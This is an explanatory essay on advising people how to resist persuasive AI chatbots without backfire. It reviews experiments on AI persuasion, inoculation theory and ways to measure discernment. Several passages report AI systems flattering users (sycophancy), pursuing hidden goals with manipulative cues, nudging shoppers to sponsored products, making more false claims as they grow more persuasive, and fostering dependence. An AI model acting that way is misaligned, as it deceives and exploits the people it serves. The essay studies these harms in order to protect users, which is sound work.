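# Advising people how to resist a persuasive AI without backfire

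## What makes an AI persuasive, and how can advice to resist it backfire?

A persuasive AI is a conversational AI system whose replies push the user towards a belief or a choice. Sometimes a company or campaign has instructed it to do this. In other cases, the behaviour is a by-product of training. One example is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter users even when the users are wrong.

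Long before chatbots, psychologists, marketing researchers and health campaigners developed the study of resistance to persuasion around speeches, advertisements and leaflets. People who advise the public on AI now borrow from their work. But unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can reply, so advice that helped against leaflets may do nothing against a chatbot, or may do harm.

Steering is common in ordinary use. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyzes people's everyday conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. The chatbot made no attempt to steer the user in 57.1% of turns, tried and failed in 24.6%, and tried and had the user go along in 18.3%. Steering has also become more frequent over time. Much of it is presumably harmless, such as a suggestion to try another recipe or tidy up a paragraph. But a user who follows such suggestions all day has little reason to become suspicious when one of them serves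 someone else's interests.

### Persuasion, manipulation and what the user can see

Advice on resisting a persuasive AI shouldn't make people dismiss good reasons, so it helps to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence that has open goals and works through relevant facts and sound reasons. Such persuasion succeeds only if the case survives the listener's own scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information.

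Other definitions put more weight on concealment. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen et al., 2026) defines manipulation as pursuing an undisclosed objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect, and persuasion as arguing openly for a position that the listener can judge on its merits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding.

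A chatbot could tell a customer only true things about a pension, but choose them because the provider pays for each sale. That selection would look suspect to anyone who knew about the payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated March 2026) allows that even accurate information can manipulate, depending on which facts are presented. It also shows that philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. Some define it as bypassing reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure, but each definition misses clear cases. For example, a teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative.

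Chatbot users usually cannot tell which kind of influence is at work, mainly because they cannot see what its replies are meant to achieve. They do know that they are talking to a machine. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no label still recognised their partner as an AI chatbot. But Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) observe in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that steered replies may simply feel like personal, helpful advice.

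The wording of an AI's replies also reveals little about how persuasive they are. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using Google's model Gemini 3 Pro. Each experiment used two versions of the AI, both with a hidden goal such as winning support for a policy. One was instructed to use manipulative cues (appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, pressure to conform). The other was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. On public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such a cue, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more minds than a set of biased information cards did, with no significant difference between the two. A user watching for manipulative cues would have found none in about nine out of ten replies from the second version, but would have been about as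 likely to change their mind.

The pattern was less clear on other topics. On investments, the version with manipulative instructions strengthened the existing views of more people, and on health supplements it was better at reversing them. So spotting tactics helps in some settings, but it is a poor general test of whether someone is steering you.

### The vocabulary of resistance

Researchers measure persuasion as a persuasion shift, the change in a person's attitude towards the persuader's position, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that people who discuss a policy with a chatbot move from 40 to 52 on average, while similar people who chat about something neutral move from 40 to 42. Researchers would attribute 10 of the 12 points to the persuasive conversation.

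Forewarning means telling people before a message that someone will try to persuade them, or what the persuader will argue. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) report in their review, *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, that forewarning works better when some time passes between the warning and the message, because people use that time to prepare objections. Producing such objections, silently or aloud, is called counterarguing. Many kinds of resistance depend on it, but people seem to do it less with machines. Tomaino (2026) reports in *From People to Prompts* that people argue less when they believe their partner is an AI.

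Inoculation, named by analogy with vaccination, goes further than forewarning. It warns people that their view will be attacked, and also shows them weakened forms of the attack with rebuttals. The hope is that they will have a defence ready when they meet the full-strength version.

Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about persuaders' motives and tactics, and uses to cope with them. For instance, many people know that advertisers use puppies to make viewers like a product, and they discount the advertisement. This knowledge grows with age and exposure to marketing, according to Fransen and colleagues' review. Because chatbots are new, people have had less chance to learn how they persuade and are less prepared to cope with it.

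Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone feels they are losing, and it shows as anger and mental counterargument. Wording such as "you must" tends to provoke it, and guilt appeals provoke the anger that comes with it. Reactance can protect people from persuasion, because irritated listeners argue back. But advice about resisting persuasion also tries to change what people do, so they can just as easily become irritated with the adviser.

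All of these defences take effort. Fransen and Fennis point out in *Comparing the Impact of Explicit and Implicit Resistance Induction Strategies* that warnings of persuasive intent require mental capacity that people typically cannot or will not spare. Someone asking a chatbot about a mortgage late in the evening is probably in that position.

### Where the persuasive power comes from

The best evidence suggests that AI persuasiveness comes mainly from something more ordinary than the psychological profiling that people commonly fear. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed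 to persuade them of it. They could leave after two turns with full pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

The average shift across conditions was 9.4 points. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 41% more. With GPT-4.5, a conversation moved people 52% more than a message did.

The researchers then varied one thing at a time. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for basic training. Personalisation made little difference. Giving the model a participant's prior opinion and reasons, or training it on demographic and political details, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1.

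Instructions made a larger difference. The team tested eight strategies, including storytelling, recasting the issue in the listener's moral terms, and "deep canvassing", a technique human campaigners use in long doorstep conversations. A plain instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare request to be as persuasive as possible, a gain of 27%. Moral recasting and deep canvassing did worse than the bare request.

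Further training, after the basic training that gives a model its general abilities, also made models more persuasive. The researchers built a reward model, a second AI system that had learned from tens of thousands of earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On openly available models this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. It made a small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the ability is not confined to a few rich laboratories. This method added much less to large commercial models, but the companies' own training had already made a big difference there. Two releases of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

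Most of the successful changes came with more claims. The team counted the checkable factual statements in each conversation and found that strategies were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had trained themselves. This does not prove that each added fact persuades by itself, because an instruction to use evidence also changes the tone and structure of a reply. Still, the link is hard to dismiss because it held across instructions and training methods.

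Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when GPT-4o (the March 2025 release) was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Some of the reward model's gain in persuasion also came with more errors.

Falsehoods do not appear to be what makes an AI persuasive. When the team explicitly told one large model to make things up, its error rate rose a little but its persuasiveness did not increase. The errors look like a by-product of producing many claims. This is a problem for anyone giving advice, because a user who caught every false statement would still face a long, one-sided list of true ones.

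Finally, the researchers estimated that an AI with every advantage combined would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who began by disagreeing. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

### Against debaters and canvassers

Those experiments had no human persuaders for comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI systems with people who persuade in competitions or for a living. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The first three experiments dealt with ten British policy questions.

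The most persuasive human competitors could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had each held roughly 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with a neutral chat, and how far ahead the AI was.

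| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasion shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | About 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

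No individual human did better than the AI average. The AI also drew larger donations. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Forty-three debaters came back for coaching and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching they made 54% more factual claims, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

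Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. In a new condition, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of under two points either way.

The slower, terser AI also made fewer claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment dropped only about half as far. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, being an AI made no detectable difference. The simplest reading is that the AI had no special rhetorical skill but could present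 three times as much material in the same conversation, and coaching cannot make a human type that fast.

The handicap changed length and speed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters more. The experiment also doesn't show why volume persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The right advice depends on the explanation. If people judge a case by its length, it may be enough to tell them that a chatbot can produce a long list for either side. If each claim adds to the effect, that warning will not help much, and people would need to see fewer claims.

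People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Telling people to trust their instinct for a lie therefore does little to protect them.

AI may be less persuasive outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds strong results in studies but no evidence of the same effect outside them, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the AI's lead over professionals probably does not extend to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, suggests this is because it is hard to get people's attention and even harder to change their existing views. Participants in these studies were paid to talk, but a voter can delete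 an unwanted message from a campaign bot.

This argument is good for mass campaigns but weaker for an assistant that a person willingly opens several times a day, because the assistant already has that person's attention. Most users would need advice for the second situation.

### How an AI differs from a human persuader

Advice that people learned from dealing with salesmen and canvassers needs several adjustments for AI, partly because an AI does not tire. This mattered little in the experiments, where even the humans showed no sign of fatigue over a series of conversations. It matters a good deal when the persuader answers every objection and returns after a refusal, because trying to outlast it, which can work with a human caller, does not work with software.

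An AI also answers at once, which leaves people no pauses in which to think of objections. Each additional reply costs its operator next to nothing. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments earned £140 an hour, and outside an experiment that expense is a reason to give up on a stubborn prospect and try the next one. The saving is smaller when a campaign has to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, against $100 by traditional methods. When users open an assistant themselves, there is no cost to reach them.

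An AI may hide its sponsor, and a general-purpose chat window looks the same whoever is paying. A salesman can also lie about his commission, but customers can infer a good deal about his interests from the shop he works in.

The last difference favours the user. People often give way to others to avoid disapproval, like the patient in the Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion who takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. A user doesn't need to please a chatbot and can leave mid-conversation without embarrassment, which is harder with a human persuader. This advantage shrinks when people have grown attached to a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which AI products built to hold users' attention, including some companion chatbots, fostered psychological dependence.

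### Four ways for advice to backfire

Resistance advice backfires when it leaves people worse off than no advice would have. Advice that merely fails to help does not count. To detect backfire, researchers should compare people who received the advice with similar people who did not. If the advised group was persuaded less, that alone does not show the advice helped, because the AI may have been right. About four in five claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, so a user who rejected everything would have rejected many more true claims than false ones. The aim is selective resistance, which means resisting misleading persuasion more while staying open to accurate information.

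People defy the advice out of reactance. They feel ordered about and do the opposite of what the adviser wanted. Fransen and colleagues connect this boomerang effect with forceful or dogmatic wording. For example, a son tells his mother that she must stop asking a chatbot about her savings, and she asks it more often and stops telling him about it.

Distrust of accurate information is harder to notice because it looks like caution. Smith and colleagues raise the risk that poorly calibrated warnings can make people doubt everything an AI produces. For example, a man who has read that chatbots manipulate people might ignore an AI's correct alert that two of his medicines are dangerous together.

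Advice can create false confidence when people assume that having received it makes them safe. People already tend to think that bad things happen to others, and a lesson in spotting tricks can strengthen that belief without making them any better at it. Most people are poor at spotting bias to begin with. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested shoppers with a chatbot that nudged them towards sponsored products. Nearly two in three failed to identify the bias, even in the version of the test where detection was highest. For example, a shopper who has memorised a list of sales tricks might see none of them in the chat and buy the sponsored product without suspicion.

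The last kind of backfire happens only with persuaders that reply. A tactic meant to resist persuasion can give the persuader more openings by prolonging the conversation or inviting further arguments. For example, a voter who follows advice to demand evidence for every claim might receive twenty new claims, all supporting the same side. This risk is an inference from two findings, that conversation persuades more than a single message and that persuasion rises with the number of claims. Neither finding comes from comparing users who asked for evidence with users who didn't, and some users who ask will discover that the evidence is bad.

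## Does practising on weakened arguments protect people later?

Inoculation is the most thoroughly studied way of preparing people to resist persuasion. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), the psychologist William McGuire, who devised the method, compared a person who never hears objections to a belief to someone raised in a germ-free environment. He reasoned that people tend to avoid arguments against what they already think, so they grow confident in their beliefs without learning to defend them. The first strong attack can then badly damage those beliefs.

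Childhood vaccination may be a present-day example. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that for years parents accepted it without thinking about why it matters or learning to answer its critics. That may be one reason more of them now have doubts.

### The two parts of an inoculation

An inoculation has two parts. The first is what researchers call a threat, meaning only the realisation that one's belief is open to attack. An explicit warning can produce it, and so can the surprise of reading a counterargument to something that seemed obvious. The threat should give people a reason to prepare. The second part is the rebuttal of weakened counterarguments.

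One of McGuire's examples was the belief that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. His lesson told people that they might hear misguided attacks on it, such as the claim that routine check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and then explained why that claim fails.

McGuire expected such a lesson to give people ready answers and also, by showing them that their belief is vulnerable, to motivate them to look for more reasons to hold it. He thought those reasons would help against objections the lesson never mentioned. This prediction matters most for anyone facing an AI, because nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might say.

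Many modern lessons deal with techniques instead of topics. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short videos about common tricks: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. They tested the videos in six randomised experiments with 6,464 people and in a field study on YouTube with 22,632. Viewers became better at recognising the tricks and more confident that they could. (Whether such lessons improve discernment or just make people doubt everything is a separate question.)

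Lessons about a topic make people think of reasons for their own position, which strengthens their belief in it. Fransen and colleagues think that lessons about manipulation techniques leave out this essential step. Those lessons help people notice that a message is manipulative, but people may notice this and still be persuaded.

### The founding experiment and its replication

McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis published the first test of the theory in 1961. They chose beliefs that almost everyone shared and nobody questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often, and called them cultural truisms. Students' agreement averaged more than 13 on a scale from 1 to 15, which left plenty of room for an attack to lower it and for a defence to limit the drop.

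For some beliefs, students read a few counterarguments along with rebuttals. For others, they read only supporting arguments, which researchers call a supportive defence, and for the rest they had no preparation. A few days later, they read a strong attack on each belief. The attack did the least damage where students had seen counterarguments and rebuttals, which protected them better than supporting arguments alone.

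McGuire's follow-up experiment, with 168 students at the University of Illinois, is more informative about AI because it varied which arguments the attack used. The beliefs were about annual check-ups, yearly chest X-rays, penicillin and brushing after every meal. To hide the purpose, McGuire told the students he was developing a test of analytic ability for selecting senior government staff. They read essays of about 600 words, some defending a belief and some attacking it, and later rated how much they agreed with the beliefs.

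| What students read before the attack | Belief after the attack (1 to 15) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and no attack followed | 12.44 |
| Nothing | 9.94 |
| Reasons for the belief | 10.54 |
| Rebuttals of the arguments that the attack used | 12.16 |
| Rebuttals of other arguments | 9.96 |
| Rebuttals of other arguments, plus reasons for the belief | 11.25 |

Rebuttals protected students almost completely when the attack repeated arguments they had seen, but not at all when it used new ones. If students had also read reasons for their belief, a new argument weakened it only about half as much as it did for unprepared students. McGuire's explanation was that people skim such reasons when their belief seems obviously true, and pay attention to them only after learning that it has critics.

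The supportive lesson also produced false confidence. Students who read only reasons for a belief, with no attack afterwards, scored 13.48, the highest figure in the experiment. Students who had the same lesson and then read an attack scored nearly as low as those who had received no lesson. Asking people how sure they feel at the end of a lesson is therefore a bad way to find out whether it has protected them.

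McGuire also had some students read the attack before the rebuttal. Their beliefs ended up at 12.31, about the same as when the rebuttal came first. So a good rebuttal may still help someone who has already had a persuasive conversation.

The early reports gave too little statistical detail to calculate exact effect sizes, so Fransen and colleagues closely replicated the founding experiment with Dutch students. They used one belief from the 1961 study, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind, and a second, that investing in education is important. Students read either an essay of 700 to 800 words or nothing, then returned two to seven days later for the attack. The analysis covered 679 students.

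Belief fell by 2.22 points on the 15-point scale among students who had received no lesson, by 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments, and by only 1.40 among those who had read counterarguments and rebuttals. The main finding still held sixty years later, but the advantage of reading counterarguments and rebuttals over having no lesson was about half what the team estimated for the original experiment.

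The evidence of protection was weaker for antibiotics than for education. On education, inoculated students lost 1.74 points, compared with 3.04 for unprepared students. On antibiotics, the losses were 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that could be due to chance. The team had reused McGuire's original texts on antibiotics, and arguments from 1961 may no longer have seemed credible.

The researchers also had trouble finding truisms. In a pilot test, none of the original beliefs averaged 13 or higher, and 188 students dropped out of the main study because they doubted at least one of the two statements. Beliefs that nobody questions are evidently rarer than they were, so a theory built on them applies to fewer cases.

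Inoculation also doesn't depend on the belief being right. McGuire's lessons defended yearly chest X-rays for everyone, which doctors no longer recommend. A student who kept resisting arguments against these X-rays would have been worse off. A lesson that protects every existing belief equally could backfire in the same way.

### The average over 54 cases

John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 cases in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). Inoculation increased resistance to persuasion by an average of 0.43 standard deviations compared with no treatment, which means the average inoculated person resists more than about two-thirds of untreated people do. The advantage over supportive messages was about half as large, at 0.22. Fransen and colleagues point out that only about half the studies compared inoculation with supportive messages, and that the analysis excludes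 McGuire's own experiments because they reported too few statistics.

In the meta-analysis, inoculation protected people on average about as well against new arguments as against those in the lesson. This contradicts McGuire's result with rebuttals alone. One possible reason is that later studies mostly covered contested subjects, on which people already had their own reasons for their views, whereas McGuire's students had probably never needed reasons for brushing their teeth. This explanation would fit his finding that supporting reasons helped against new arguments, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

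The data did not support two other parts of the theory. People who felt more threatened did not resist significantly more, although threat is supposed to drive the whole process. Protection was about equal whether the attack came immediately after the lesson or after a moderate delay, and it declined after about two weeks, whereas the theory predicts an ideal delay during which people build up their defences.

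### How quickly protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence on how protection fades. It reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people in total. One experiment used a text about climate science, and three used a short video about emotional language. The other used *Bad News*, a game in which players spread fake news and learn six manipulation techniques. Some participants received a booster about nine days later. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

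| Lesson | Immediately | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

In the climate experiment, participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. The petition lowered the estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80% among people who had not read the lesson. Those who had just read the lesson raised their estimate from 85% to 92% despite the petition, so it must have informed them as well as protected them. After eight days, the lesson's effect had roughly halved, to 0.38.

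The game had the largest immediate effect, but that effect also faded fastest. After nine days the researchers could no longer detect it with confidence. The game covers six techniques and many subjects, so players have more to remember than readers of a text about a single claim.

Maertens and colleagues are inconsistent about how long the effect of videos lasts. In their summary, they report that it can last a month, as it did in the largest experiment, but in their discussion they say it disappears within two weeks without a booster. The safest reading is that a small effect sometimes lasts a month.

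People's memory of the lesson predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. The video experiment tested this with three boosters: a repeat of the original video, a reminder of how to spot emotional language, and another warning about the danger of misinformation. After 29 days, the group that got the reminder showed an effect of 0.44, larger than the original effect. The repeat and the warning produced effects of 0.25 and 0.26, barely above the 0.23 with no booster, and the warning did not make people more motivated.

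The evidence for boosters was weaker elsewhere. Rereading the climate text appeared to help, but the difference between one reading and two could have been due to chance. Playing the game a second time improved players' memory of the lesson but gave no detectable protection a month later. Still, both this research and the meta-analysis are evidence against frightening people. A short reminder of what to look for is likely to do more good than another warning that chatbots are dangerous.

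Maertens and colleagues warn that psychological inoculation generally protects less than a vaccine and wears off sooner. They found that most of the loss comes early, as with ordinary forgetting, so a lesson in school or at the start of a new job would fade long before most of the conversations it was meant for.

### When a chatbot gives the lesson

A leaflet gives every reader the same objections, including ones they can already answer, whereas a chatbot can respond to what each person thinks and make them produce their own rebuttals. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) try this with a system they built called MindFort. Its chatbot, Forty, first defends a misconception and then helps the user disprove it, usually by asking for evidence and suggesting where to look, without supplying the answer.

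The researchers recruited 65 people and analysed the results of 61, excluding four who failed an attention check. Each participant worked through four topics: exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. On one topic they talked with Forty, on another they read an essay supporting the correct belief, on a third they researched and wrote rebuttals themselves, and on the fourth they received no preparation. Immediately after each lesson, they read a persuasive essay full of misinformation.

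Participants' certainty in the true statement fell by 0.5 points on a 15-point scale when they had prepared with the chatbot lesson, 1.62 when they had prepared by writing, 1.8 by reading and 2.18 with no preparation. The chatbot's advantage over no preparation was statistically significant, but its advantages over reading and writing were not. After the team adjusted for how easily each person had changed their mind without preparation, the chatbot did beat both reading and writing.

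This evidence is weak. When the researchers used a statistical model that allowed for differences between both people and topics, none of the three lessons was distinguishable from no preparation. The chatbot's estimated benefit fell to 0.32 points, with an uncertainty larger than the benefit. Sixty-one people are too few to show whether the lessons work, and the differences between topics were large.

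The conversations also revealed a problem with the method. Forty had to both attack a belief and help the user defend it, and its helpfulness made the attack less threatening. One participant complained that it seemed to change its position, and another reported losing a little confidence in a correct belief. Szabó and colleagues suggest using separate chatbots as attacker and helper, which would at least show users which one to argue with.

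Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment just before the 2024 American presidential election, described in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. "Prebunking" means inoculation against misinformation. They studied 5,432 registered voters and reached 4,385 of them again after the election. About nine in ten talked with a chatbot and the rest read an article, both produced with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot or article rebutted rumours either about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the electoral rolls. A comparison group received material on neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims.

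The lesson reduced belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the neutral material. About a week later the difference was 0.20 points. These effects are small, but the lesson more than offset the effect of the articles. Belief rose by 0.19 points among people given the neutral material and fell by 0.13 points among those given the lesson. Trust in the national election also rose slightly, though the researchers could no longer detect the increase once people knew who had won.

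The chatbot had no clear advantage over the article in reducing belief in rumours. So few people read the article that the experiment could have missed a small difference, but a large one is unlikely. Until there is better evidence, a written lesson is the more sensible choice because it costs less, anyone can check it before publication, and people don't have to trust one chatbot to protect them from another.

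### Facing arguments that nobody prepared for

An AI can produce a new argument each time a user answers the last one. The meta-analysis is the best evidence that inoculation might still help, since it found that inoculation protected people equally well against new arguments and those already rebutted. The election experiment also supports this, because voters who had received a lesson about one group of rumours believed the other group less too, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 a week later. Those effects were larger than for the rumours that the lesson had rebutted.

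However, the two groups of rumours were closely related, and the chatbot had also received general facts about election security, so some voters may have learned facts that bear on both. In the studies behind the meta-analysis, "new" arguments were ones that the lesson had left out, but the researchers wrote them beforehand and gave them to everyone. A chatbot can instead tailor its argument to the reasons a person gives. McGuire's experiment suggests that it is sensible to prepare reasons for one's own position as well as answers to the other side's, because the answers alone may be useless once the subject changes.

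Many people talking to an AI have no settled belief on the subject. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults, who each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. These people had no settled belief to inoculate in McGuire's sense, and neither does someone asking which mortgage to take. The election experiment gives some hope for contested subjects, because belief in the rumours started near the middle of the scale, at 4.7 out of 10. But the lesson in that experiment rebutted a known falsehood, and there is none to rebut when someone is choosing between two reasonable mortgages.

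Lessons about techniques look better suited to such cases because the teacher doesn't need to know the subject. But the existing lessons teach the wrong techniques. They concentrate on emotional language, scapegoating and similar tricks, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's persuasiveness is correlated with the number of claims it makes. A user who had learned to spot emotional language might not notice anything wrong with a long, calm, one-sided list of facts.

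A lesson could use weakened examples of such lists instead. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) makes the related proposal that people should experience how AI systems fail, because hearing about it is not enough. Its argument is theoretical, and separate trials are needed to test whether teaching people how these systems work makes them harder to persuade.

The election study also followed people for about a week, and Maertens and colleagues for about a month, but people use the same assistant for years. A persistent persuader can keep trying after the lesson has faded.

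The largest gap is that none of these inoculation tests used a persuader that could reply. The attack was always a fixed text, such as an essay, a petition, a social media post or a news article, so it could not answer a reader who remembered the rebuttal. A chatbot would concede the point, dispute it or change the subject, and then respond to the next objection.

Practice in defending a belief aloud might prepare people for this. *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion* (Quereshi and Strauss, 1980) extended inoculation to a disputed belief by having people defend it in a live group, and the results favoured the method. MindFort gave its users similar practice, but then tested them with an essay. An inoculated user might recognise the first few arguments and become more careful about the rest, or might give the one rebuttal they learned, get a fluent answer, and decide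 that their side has no arguments left.

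## Does preparation sharpen judgment or only spread distrust?

Many of the inoculation tests described so far measured only how well people resisted a false or hostile message, so someone who rejected every message would have scored perfectly. To find out whether a lesson improves judgment, researchers also have to show people messages that deserve belief and see whether they still accept them.

### Telling better judgment from more suspicion

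Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish better judgment from greater distrust. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the method to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who can't tell aircraft from static might report every blip, which catches every aircraft but raises many false alarms, or report almost nothing, which avoids false alarms but misses most aircraft.

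The same goes for claims. When a person accepts a true claim, researchers call it a hit, and when a person accepts a false claim, they call it a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that someone accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that they accept. Two formulas turn these rates into separate scores for discernment (d′) and response bias (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

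c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. A negative c means a person leans towards accepting claims, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them.

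The next table uses invented figures for three groups that each judge 100 true claims and 100 false ones. One group received no advice, and the other two each received a different kind.

| Group (invented figures) | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Advice A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Advice B | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

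Both pieces of advice halve belief in false claims, so they would look equally good in a study that used only false claims. But advice A improves discernment (d′), while advice B leaves it unchanged and makes people reject 20 more of the 100 true claims. Advice A also raises c, because people who accept fewer false claims accept fewer claims overall. A rise in c is therefore a warning sign only when d′ does not rise too.

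How much harm advice B does depends on how often the persuader is right. With an AI as accurate as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, advice B would stop a user from believing about four false claims in every hundred, but also about sixteen true ones. That could still be worthwhile if believing one of the four false claims would have cost the user their savings, but the advice does more harm than good against an AI that mostly tells the truth about everyday matters.

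People also start out more suspicious than campaigns against misinformation tend to assume. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants were good at telling true news from false, and when they erred, they were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. This finding may not carry over from news to chatbots, but it means that a lesson that only adds suspicion pushes many people further in a direction they already lean.

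### The dispute over games and videos

The argument about inoculation began when *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed data from five earlier studies. Four had tested *Bad News*, the game in which players spread fake news to learn its tricks, and the fifth had tested *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Players rated news items before and after the game, and the original researchers had mostly compared average ratings. One team had collected ratings of true items but left them out of its paper.

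Because players had answered on seven-point scales, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham treated each point in turn as the dividing line between "true" and "false", instead of using a single one. They plotted the hit rate against the false alarm rate each time and measured the area under the resulting curve. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a better rating than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their measure of response bias runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean more suspicion. The table shows some of their results.

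| What people did between the two ratings | People | Discernment, before and after | Suspicion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played *Bad News* (famous true headlines) | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Played *Bad News* (obscure true headlines) | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Played Tetris (same obscure headlines) | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Played *Go Viral!* | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
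| Comparison group for *Go Viral!* | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

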